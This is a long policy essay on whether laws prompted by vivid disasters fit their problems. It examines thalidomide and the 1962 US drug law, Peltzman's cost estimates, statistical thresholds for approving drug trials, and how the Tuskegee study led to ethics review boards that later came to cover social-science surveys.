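There is reasonable evidence that registration has prevented some crime, though it comes largely from one study. The case for notification, the part that Megan's death inspired, is weaker. Notification was meant to stop known offenders from attacking again, but studies have found that it either has no effect on reoffending or increases it, so the rule looks mistargeted. It may also do harm by making it harder for people to find work and housing after prison. Any benefit probably comes from deterring people who have never been on a register, which its supporters had not promised.

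### In defence of the single case

The maxim has had many critics besides Corbin and Denning, and their objections apply to legislation as well as court decisions. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), agrees with much of Schauer's argument but thinks that legislators who work without a concrete case make mistakes of their own. Congress wrote the RICO statute to fight the Mafia, and lawyers later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress also passed the Endangered Species Act without foreseeing that it would halt a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter. Testing the drafts against a few real disputes might have revealed such problems.

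RICO, however, can support either side. Its drafters had one case in mind, the Mafia, but the statute's wording reached well beyond it, which closely resembles the penumbra problem. Considering several different cases would have helped them more than considering one or none.

Rachlinski also draws on a well-known psychology experiment. People see four cards showing E, F, 3 and 8, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and are asked which two they must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an odd number on its back. Only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, so the answer is E and 8, but fewer than a quarter of people get it right, and most turn over the 3. In another version, people must check for underage drinking among four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. The logic is the same, but about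 three quarters correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's glass.

A familiar, concrete setting can help people reason about a rule, but it doesn't help them judge how often people break it, and Schauer and Zeckhauser worry about misjudging that frequency. Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures are better in general, since courts tend to miss the wider pattern and legislatures tend to miss individual differences. Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's account of the risks persuasive but his overall verdict too severe, at least for judges who work in the traditional way.

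*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of leaving things to the courts. It argues that new technology tends to frighten people into demanding special laws when general principles, such as the duty to take reasonable care, would usually be enough. When passenger lifts spread in the nineteenth century, courts asked whether owners and builders had been careful, while legislatures wrote detailed rules, some of them odd. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and women complained that the real purpose was to keep the jobs for men.

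Dickinson thinks that existing law can deal with artificial intelligence in the same way. Libel law requires a publisher who was at fault, not a human author, so it can handle cases that look new, such as ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. He concedes that self-driving car accidents are harder, because it may be impossible to trace a crash to anyone's mistake. Even then, courts could make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or presume it was careless unless it proves otherwise. They have long experience with both approaches.

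His history of lifts also shows the harm that the slow approach can do. In an 1895 Wisconsin case he cites, the court rejected a claim against a lift manufacturer because the person suing had no contract with the company. Winterbottom had lost on the same ground 53 years earlier. Courts eventually corrected that rule, but they can act only when someone brings a suitable case, and the people who lost in the meantime received nothing. Some early lift laws, moreover, required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson does not compare the number of lives these saved with the burden of the sillier rules, so we can't conclude from his history that courts alone would have done better.

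Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that a rule that is too strict for the average case sometimes makes sense, if it is the only effective way to control a rare but very serious harm. They object to lawmakers mistaking the rare case for a common one. A legislature has not made that mistake if it knows an event is unusual and still decides that preventing it justifies the burden on everyone else.

The evidence for the maxim itself is thin. Schauer and Zeckhauser acknowledge the irony of using memorable and possibly unrepresentative examples to show that such examples mislead people. Their paper uses *Sullivan* and the McDonald's verdict because both are striking, and a reader could as easily collect striking cases that led to good rules. A fair test would take a random sample of laws and court rulings, compare the event behind each one with the cases that law or ruling later governed, and check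 whether the rules that began with unusual events worked out worse than the rest.

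## Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Two disasters a generation apart shaped American drug law. In 1938 Congress responded to a mass poisoning by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which dealt directly with the cause. In 1962 it responded to thalidomide, a sedative that deformed babies in the womb, mainly by requiring proof that drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. Economists have argued ever since about how much harm the 1962 requirement has done.

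### The elixir and the law of 1938

In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would swallow easily. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The law did not require safety tests, and the company did none. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Those six gallons killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. The FDA could seize the product only because it was mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not.

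A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress for five years. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), its sponsors and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but it had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving, and public anger reshaped the part on drugs to prevent another such poisoning, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. From June 1938 a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The new rule fitted the event well, because a simple test on animals would have shown that the elixir was poisonous.

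### Kelsey and thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative without side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Richardson-Merrell, the drug's American licensee, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* notes that some 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug.

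Kelsey thought the safety data were poor. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. She read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose long-term patients had developed pain in their arms and legs, a possible sign of nerve damage. In May 1961 she reminded the company that the burden of proving safety "lies with the applicant", according to Upworthy Science's *How one doctor single-handedly saved thousands of babies from birth defects*. That November Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany, after doctors there and in Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Richardson-Merrell gave up its application early in 1962. By then thalidomide had injured an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries.

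Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but the nerve damage was a warning, and she also asked for evidence about the drug's effects on the fetus. The Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2024) therefore goes too far in arguing that nothing in the data then available gave FDA reviewers reason to suspect the drug's dangers. Kelsey's delay kept thalidomide off the U.S. market until birth defects in countries that had approved it sooner proved the harm.

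Thalidomide still reached patients in the United States, because the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, with almost no supervision. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant, and had no legal duty to mention that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. WETA's total of 17 American cases appears to include mothers who got the drug abroad.

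### An old bill in a new crisis

Newspapers reported Kelsey's resistance in July 1962, which opened a policy window for a bill that had grown out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, begun in 1959. According to Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the main complaint was that companies patented slight variants of existing drugs, made exaggerated claims for them and charged far more than the drugs were worth. A former medical director of a drug company testified that, with luck and good promotion, even "a bag of asafetida", a foul-smelling resin, could pass for a wonder drug if it had a novel chemical side chain.

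Kefauver wanted to go much further than the final law. According to Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, he proposed refusing patents on variants that worked no better than the original. He also proposed requiring companies to license every patented drug to competitors after three years, for a royalty of at most 8 percent. Congress left out both proposals but kept his requirement that companies prove a new drug works. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Peltzman doubts they would have passed without thalidomide.

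The main provision of the 1962 law, which required proof that a drug was effective, was mistargeted as a response to the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it out. The drug was unsafe, and Kelsey had already stopped it under the safety law of 1938.

Other provisions fitted the thalidomide case better. The law dealt with the casual way in which 20,000 Americans had received the drug by requiring companies to give the FDA their animal results and a testing plan before trying a drug on people, and by requiring investigators to obtain their subjects' consent. It also removed the deadline that Kelsey had had to keep restarting, so the FDA no longer had to object within a fixed period to keep a drug off the market.

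Effectiveness also matters to safety, because every powerful drug does some harm and a regulator can't judge whether the risk is acceptable without knowing the benefit. George Larrick, then head of the FDA, told Congress in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market. Before 1962 the agency considered benefits informally but had no power to demand evidence of them. There was a reasonable case for giving it that power, but thalidomide was not part of that case.

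### Two ways to get a drug wrong

A regulator can approve a bad drug or delay a good one. Both mistakes can kill, but the first is much easier for the public to see. When a bad drug injures people, their doctors can often trace the injuries to it, and newspapers can print their names and photographs. When a patient dies of heart disease while a useful heart drug awaits approval, the death looks like any other death from heart disease. Even if a trial later shows that the drug prevents one death in five, nobody can say which of the patients who died would have been saved.

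Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from failing to approve a good one. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could not find a single case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

After 1962, getting a drug approved took far more work. Seidman quotes figures from the company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968. Those pages included records of tests that protected patients and paperwork that only delayed treatment.

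The right decision also depends on who will take the drug. "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today," an FDA lawyer told Seidman. In 2006 the FDA approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how the 1962 law had affected people who bought medicines. He first estimated how many new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient never sold before, would have appeared each year without the law. His equation, fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, used the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, close to the earlier average. Companies introduced about 16, and Peltzman attributed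 the whole difference to the law.

Losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if they were worthless, so he examined drug sales. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. But sales hardly fell, and drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of the prescriptions in their categories a year after launch and the same share three years later.

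Peltzman then used prices and sales to estimate consumer surplus, which is the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. One year's new drugs had yielded a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it, a loss of $42 million a year. Since a drug stays useful for a long time, he treated this as a permanent yearly loss and converted it to a single sum at an interest rate of 10 percent:

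present value of the loss = $42 million / 0.10 = $420 million

Each year's missing drugs added another loss of this size. After adjusting for changes in demand, he estimated the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year, and added $50 million because new drugs had helped to hold down the price of old ones. He weighed this against the money people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. The most generous estimate of that saving was $100 million to $150 million a year, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. He concluded that the law was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

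These figures leave out unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs. In separate work, Peltzman compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, and concluded that including these drugs made the loss larger. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented or how many advances it had delayed.

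### What the critics found

The number of new drugs per year began to fall before the law passed, from 63 in 1959 to 27 in the last year before passage. Peltzman's equation reproduces this drop, but he had fitted it to 15 years that included the drop, so the match is weak evidence that the equation could predict the years that followed.

New drugs also became rarer in Britain, France and Germany, and Schmidt argued that researchers everywhere had already made the easier discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so much that they would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

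*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British companies drew on the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In more detailed calculations, it raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise.

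The true effect could be larger. Britain tightened its safety checks in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American rules, so some of the British decline may have come from regulation. But the comparison has only two years of British data from before the law. The comparison supports Peltzman's claim that the law held back new drugs, but not his claim that the law explains the whole decline.

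Another objection is that some of the missing drugs would have been ineffective. Using the American Medical Association's drug guide, Peltzman found that 8 of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 might not work, compared with 2 of 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. He thought this evidence was too weak to show that the law had screened out bad drugs, and suggested that an arbitrary limit on new drugs would have done about as well. But an arbitrary limit seems unlikely to have cut the share of doubtful drugs from 10 percent to 2 percent.

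Peltzman's use of sales to measure value is harder to defend. Seidman notes that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, because many patients recover anyway. Steady sales may therefore show only that doctors still believed in a drug. The new law led the FDA to review medicines approved between 1938 and 1962, and the results support Seidman's objection. By 1984 the agency had found more than 1,000 products ineffective, nearly a third of those it had reviewed, and doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades. But many were combinations of existing ingredients, which Peltzman left out of his main estimate. Doctors also learned something from experience, since he found that the newer drugs the medical association doubted lost about 13 percent of their market share each year.

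Kefauver's price controls had failed in Congress, but his rule on effectiveness indirectly helped to bring drug prices down through the review. In 1969 the FDA let companies skip new clinical trials when they copied old drugs it had already judged effective. Hemphill and Sampat trace the American generic drug industry to this decision. A 1984 law extended the exemption to copies of newer drugs, and by the industry's own count generics saved buyers $445 billion in 2023.

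Recent work has mostly supported Peltzman on the harm done by delay. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds unprecedented net benefits from the quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Mulligan also argues that people who can't get an approved treatment often turn to untested ones, which adds to the harm of waiting. But a pandemic is an extreme case, in which a few months' delay does far more harm than usual. The vaccines had also been through randomised trials with tens of thousands of participants, so they show the value of getting proof quickly rather than of approving drugs without it.

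On this evidence, the 1962 law made new drugs substantially more expensive to develop and probably delayed or prevented some good ones. Whether it was an overcorrection depends largely on how valuable it is to know which drugs work, which Peltzman's method could barely measure.

### How strict should a trial be?

Because patients vary, a useless drug can look good in a trial by luck. Regulators usually set the threshold for success so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Lowering that chance keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones whose results happen to be disappointing.

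Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the threshold that does the least expected harm:

expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it if useless × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it if it works × harm of rejecting it)

They estimate the two harms from American data on death and disability. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the best threshold at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. Pancreatic cancer usually kills quickly and has few good treatments, so rejecting an effective drug deprives many patients of their best chance. Prostate cancer is on average much less deadly, so patients lose less by waiting, and the side effects of a useless drug matter relatively more.

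Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, in trials large enough that an effective drug would pass the usual threshold 90 percent of the time.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9% (pancreatic cancer) | 28 | fewer than 1 |
| 2.5% (usual) | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| 1.2% (prostate cancer) | 1 | 16 |

For pancreatic cancer, moving from the usual threshold to the lax one approves nearly ten more effective drugs and about 25 more useless ones. This is worthwhile if rejecting an effective drug does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as approving a useless one. For a mild disease and a toxic drug, the same trade could do far more harm than good.

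The best threshold in this example also follows from a short formula. Let z be the result a drug must reach to pass, measured in standard errors, the usual unit of chance variation in a trial. Useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones score d, which is 3.24 here. Let R be the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of rejecting an effective one. When half the candidates work, expected harm is lowest at:

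z = d/2 + ln(R)/d

If R is 3, then z is 1.62 + 0.34 = 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 2.5 percent threshold. In a trial like this one, a regulator who applies that threshold to every disease is in effect treating approving a useless drug as three times as bad as rejecting an effective one, whether the patients have months to live or decades. A threshold of 27.9 percent would be right if rejecting an effective drug were about 29 times as bad as approving a useless one, and a threshold of 1.2 percent would be right if approving a useless drug were about 8 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. The published study uses its own trial designs and estimates of harm, so these ratios are only illustrative.

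The best threshold also depends on the share of candidate drugs that work. If that share is one in ten instead of one in two, R must be multiplied by 9, and the best threshold for pancreatic cancer in this example falls from 28 percent to about 10 percent. A lax threshold might itself lower the share by encouraging companies to test weaker drugs.

### The FDA's standards in 2025 and 2026

The 1962 law requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two convincing trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence, and the agency has moved steadily toward doing so. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies per approval fell over the period, and from 2017 on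 the most common number was one.

In September 2025 the FDA set out how it could approve drugs for very rare genetic diseases on the basis of one trial and supporting evidence. During 2026 the single trial became a general standard. By December, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, was advising companies on how to plan for it.

The change could let many more useless drugs through. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials at the usual threshold (0.025 × 0.025), but a 1 in 40 chance of passing one. An effective drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial has an 81 percent chance of passing both. Supporting evidence should screen out some of the useless drugs that pass a single trial, but how many depends on how strictly reviewers judge it.

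The threshold calculation suggests that requiring only one trial is a step in the right direction for a disease like pancreatic cancer, but it may be a mistake for milder diseases with good treatments. A one-trial standard for every disease would be laxer than the old threshold but would still have the fault of treating all diseases alike.

The FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which formally combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's treatment of this earlier knowledge as information rather than opinion. These methods could make it easier to match the standard of proof to the disease, but the guidance was still a draft in March 2026.

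## Tuskegee and the ethics review of research

The drug law of 1962 required doctors, with some exceptions, to get consent before they tried a new drug on anyone. It did not help several hundred men in an Alabama study, from whom government doctors were withholding an existing drug. A reporter exposed the study in 1972, and Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later. A committee must now approve most university research on people before it starts, though much of this research carries none of the dangers of the Alabama study.

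### From Nuremberg to Tuskegee

The first well-known code of research ethics came out of a criminal trial. In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, many for experiments in which they had frozen, infected or poisoned concentration camp prisoners. The judgment included ten rules, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes voluntary consent essential. Others require researchers to base experiments on earlier animal studies and to let a subject stop the experiment. Most American doctors assumed that the code was meant for Nazis and had little to do with their own work.

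American research had abuses of its own. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, the historian Zachary Schrag (2009) describes a researcher who fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled in the late 1950s. He had their parents' consent, and reasoned that the children would catch the disease there anyway. In 1963 a respected cancer researcher injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the injections contained, because he thought the word "cancer" would upset them. Henry Beecher, a Harvard Medical School professor, included both cases in a 1966 article listing 22 unethical or questionable studies.

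By then the Tuskegee study had been running for 34 years. In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service began to follow 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, to see how the disease progresses untreated. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, by the CDC, the federal health agency that later took over the study, researchers told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments. In return the men got free examinations, meals and burial insurance. Penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers never offered it to the men. The Associated Press reported on the study in July 1972, an official panel judged it "ethically unjustified", and it ended that November. The Atlanta newspaper AJC, relying on the book *Bad Blood*, counts 28 deaths from syphilis, 100 from its complications, 40 infected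 wives and 19 children born with the disease.

The main requirements of research ethics closely match these abuses. Informed consent would have required telling the men the truth about their illness. Weighing risk against benefit should have ended the study once penicillin became available, because nothing researchers could still learn justified leaving the men sick. Fair selection of subjects rules out choosing poor Black men, who had few other ways to see a doctor, for a study that offered them no treatment. Committee review takes the decision away from researchers with a stake in the work. In 1979 a national commission based the first three requirements on principles it called respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Seligson (2008) notes that the commission's Belmont Report begins with the Nazi experiments and the Nuremberg trials and also refers to Tuskegee.

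The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had required committee review for risky studies at its own hospital since 1953. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's article, the surgeon general extended the requirement to outside scientists with Public Health Service grants. The Service was thus demanding independent review of other people's research while running the Tuskegee study. A committee would not necessarily have stopped the study. In 1969 the CDC asked a panel made up almost entirely of doctors whether to end it, and the panel advised continuing.

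As with lifeboats, the scandal gave legal force to a proposal officials already had. The health department rushed out formal regulations in May 1974, largely to keep Congress from giving the job to a new agency. Weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions with grants from the department to have review committees.

### How a review board works

Americans call such a committee an institutional review board. Universities and hospitals usually appoint their own, with at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A researcher submits a plan, a consent form and a summary of the known risks. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule. Under it, a board can approve a study only if the risks are as low as sound design allows and are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance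 of the knowledge sought. The board must also approve how the researcher will choose subjects, obtain consent and protect privacy.

The board must vote on riskier studies at a meeting and review them again at least once a year. In expedited review, one experienced member can approve some studies with minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life. A few kinds of research are exempt. But the rules' definitions of research and human subject don't depend on whether a study is dangerous. Research is an investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a human subject is, roughly, any living person whom a researcher interacts with or holds identifiable private information about.

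### How surveys and interviews came under the rules

One of the advisers behind the 1966 policy later said that he and his colleagues had "most assuredly" not meant it to cover surveys, questionnaires or records. But James Shannon, the director of NIH, thought a scientist asking about someone's sex life could cause more trouble than one using a needle. In December 1966 the Public Health Service extended the policy to the social sciences, over the objections of many social scientists. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had told NIH that anthropology "does not have subjects", only informants who trusted the researcher.

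After Tuskegee this broad policy became regulation with little further thought. Congress was worried about medicine and behaviour modification in prisons and mental hospitals, and its law covered "biomedical and behavioral research". But the department hurriedly wrote regulations that covered all the research on people it funded. One official recalled that his colleagues had expected to negotiate a version suited to every field, but never did once the urgency passed.

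The national commission had some evidence on how often such research did harm. It surveyed 2,039 projects of all kinds and found three in which a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed someone. Of 729 behavioural projects, four reported harmful effects. In 1979 the department's lawyers argued that most surveys were innocuous and that reviewing them all would distract boards from dangerous research. Charles McCarthy, the official in charge of the rules, replied that documented abuses were few because review was working. He may have been partly right, since the surveyed projects had been through review, but by his reasoning a lack of harm could never be evidence that a rule was unnecessary.

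Schrag, a critic of these rules, points out that the health officials gave no examples of harmful interviews or surveys. They could have cited the work of the sociologist Laud Humphreys, who in the late 1960s watched men having sex in public toilets, traced many of them through their car licence plates, and later interviewed them at home under the pretence of a health survey. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board, proposed exempting research on competent adults from review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or withholding something they needed or were used to having. His test would have required review of Humphreys's study but let ordinary interviews go ahead without it.

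Officials chose a list of exemptions instead, and later narrowed it. The 1981 rules exempted a survey or interview unless all three of these conditions held: the person was identifiable, disclosure could cause legal or financial harm, and the questions concerned sensitive behaviour such as drug use. McCarthy said the new rules would free about 80 percent of research from review, a figure Schrag thinks McCarthy almost certainly invented. In 1991 a committee under McCarthy narrowed the exemption by dropping the condition about sensitive behaviour and adding reputational harm to the kinds of harm that counted. Four years later the regulator advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, so many had to ask a review board to decide.

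This is the penumbra problem that Schauer and Zeckhauser describe. A rule prompted by the untreated syphilis of the Tuskegee study came to cover conversations that had nothing in common with that study except a researcher and a subject. The American Association of University Professors' report *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* found that boards too often apply clinical standards to social science. In *Vexed Again*, Schrag credits a revision of the rule completed in 2018 with some improvements but thinks it left the main problems unsolved.

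### Two disputes at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 a review board failed to protect a volunteer in exactly the kind of study such boards were meant to review. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, took part in an experiment on how the lungs resist asthma attacks. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, fell ill and died on 2 June. The federal Office for Human Research Protections, or OHRP (2001), found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published evidence linking the drug to lung damage, although a routine search would have found it. The consent form called the chemical a "medication" and did not mention lung damage. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the researchers did not report this before giving the drug to more people.

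OHRP also found that the Hopkins boards did not discuss most of the riskier new studies at a meeting, and that 18 of the last 21 meetings at the medical school had no minutes. On 19 July it suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins, which PBS's *Research Halt* put at 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants. Participants already enrolled could continue if that was best for them. Hopkins called the suspension an extreme example of regulatory excess. Three days later OHRP let studies resume if a board had reviewed them properly. Riskier studies without a proper review stayed suspended until they had one.

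The suspension was less arbitrary than Hopkins claimed, because a board that doesn't discuss a study is unlikely to notice what is missing from it. But OHRP's 31 findings and recommendations went well beyond Roche's death, to matters such as standard consent wording and written procedures. A better literature search might have saved her, but most of the other changes probably would not have. The episode also gave boards elsewhere the same incentives as drug reviewers, since a death or a missing record could shut down a university's research, but nobody would investigate a study that started late.

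The second dispute concerned a project that had made patients safer. Between March 2004 and September 2005, the Hopkins doctor Peter Pronovost and his colleagues got more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to adopt five steps to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that carry drugs into large veins. The steps included washing hands and removing unneeded catheters. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and a statistical model estimated a 66 percent reduction. The study had no comparison group, and Pronovost accepted that greater attention to infections, rather than the five steps, might have caused the fall.

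The Hopkins board had ruled the project exempt. After a written complaint, OHRP (2007) decided that it was not, because the exemption was for studies of existing records and these researchers had changed patients' care to test a hypothesis. They should have obtained a board's approval and the consent of both patients and staff. Hopkins then told Pronovost to suspend the project, according to OHRP's letter of November 2007, although people often say that the government shut it down.

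OHRP closed the case in February 2008. It agreed that the Michigan hospitals were by then using the checklist only to care for patients, so the rules no longer applied. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Its acting director said in a statement from OHRP (2008) that the rules "should not have inhibited this activity".

The hospitals had already made the steps standard practice, and the halt applied to data collection and surveys, so it may not have harmed any patient in Michigan. The larger danger was that hospitals elsewhere would hesitate to do the same. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* cites an estimate that such infections caused up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. A hospital can adopt a checklist without a board's permission,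 but this project needed permission because the researchers also wanted to find out whether the checklist worked.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate how many people die when ethics rules slow down a successful trial:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

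Their example was ISIS-2, a trial in 16 countries that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on 17,200 heart attack patients. British doctors could enrol a patient after merely mentioning that research was involved, while American doctors had to get someone who was having a heart attack to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled 177 patients a month, the United States 12, and all other countries together 322. If the United States had matched Britain, total enrolment would have been 676 patients a month, and the trial would have taken about 25 months instead of 33.5.

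The United States had about 19,633 eligible patients a month, and the treatment cut their death rate by 5.6 percentage points. Its use eventually rose by about 75 percentage points. The sum is therefore:

19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600 lives

The published figure is 6,538, presumably because Whitney and Schneider rounded less. Their calculation uses the eventual increase in treatment, even though doctors took years to adopt it. If a delay moves the whole adoption curve eight months later, the total loss equals eight months of treatment at the final level, however slowly doctors adopt it.

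The length of the delay is the weakest input. American doctors may have had other reasons for enrolling so few patients, and Whitney and Schneider admit they can't prove how much of the delay the consent rules caused. A six-month delay, with cautious values for the death rate and the rise in use, gives about 3,600 deaths, the bottom of the range in City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs*, which runs up to 10,000. The formula also assumes that doctors were waiting for this one trial. An Italian trial had already shown in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, so some doctors would probably have started using it anyway.

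The bioethicist David Hunter gives the fullest reply in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015). He argues that researchers owe patients a proper request for consent whether or not a regulator demands one, so the time this takes should not be blamed on regulation. That is a good reason to exclude some of the eight months, but a shorter form could have met the same obligation faster. Hunter also calculates the effect of review alone. Applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, and delaying ISIS-2 by that long would have led to 2,087 more deaths.

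Hunter also points out that ISIS-2 was an unusual success. Most trials don't find a treatment that saves thousands of people, and delaying a trial of a useless treatment causes no deaths, so it would be wrong to multiply 6,538 by the number of trials. He adds that researchers do other work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes. This argument is fair where researchers' time limits progress, but it is weaker for a treatment like streptokinase, which hospitals could already buy and which lacked only convincing proof.

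### What the boards prevent

Studies like those on Beecher's list have become rare in the United States, and defenders of review boards give the boards much of the credit. But journals, courts and the medical profession also became stricter in those years. Abuses can also take a long time to come to light, as those at Tuskegee did, so some recent ones may still be unknown.

Review may also protect the public's trust in medicine, which can matter more than preventing harm in any one study. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the news about Tuskegee led older Black men to avoid doctors and reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. The estimate depends partly on comparing men living near Tuskegee with men farther away, who may have differed in other ways. Even a small part of that effect would mean far more deaths than the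 128 in the study itself.

There is little direct evidence of the boards' effects. Hunter cites a study of committees' letters to researchers, which found that most of the harms the committees tried to prevent were fairly minor. Greg Koski, who ran OHRP when it suspended research at Hopkins, later admitted that there was no direct evidence that the process prevents harm. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a book by Whitney, suggests that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands, but nobody has the data to support either number.

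Even the size of the delays is in dispute. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found enough evidence to conclude that review is a burden but too little to estimate how large. They made one exception, for separate reviews of the same trial by several local boards, which they judged likely to be burdensome. In reply to a critic who saw no evidence of delay, *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026) cited a large study in which approval took a median of 216 days from the first call. That figure doesn't show how much sooner the trial would have started without a board.

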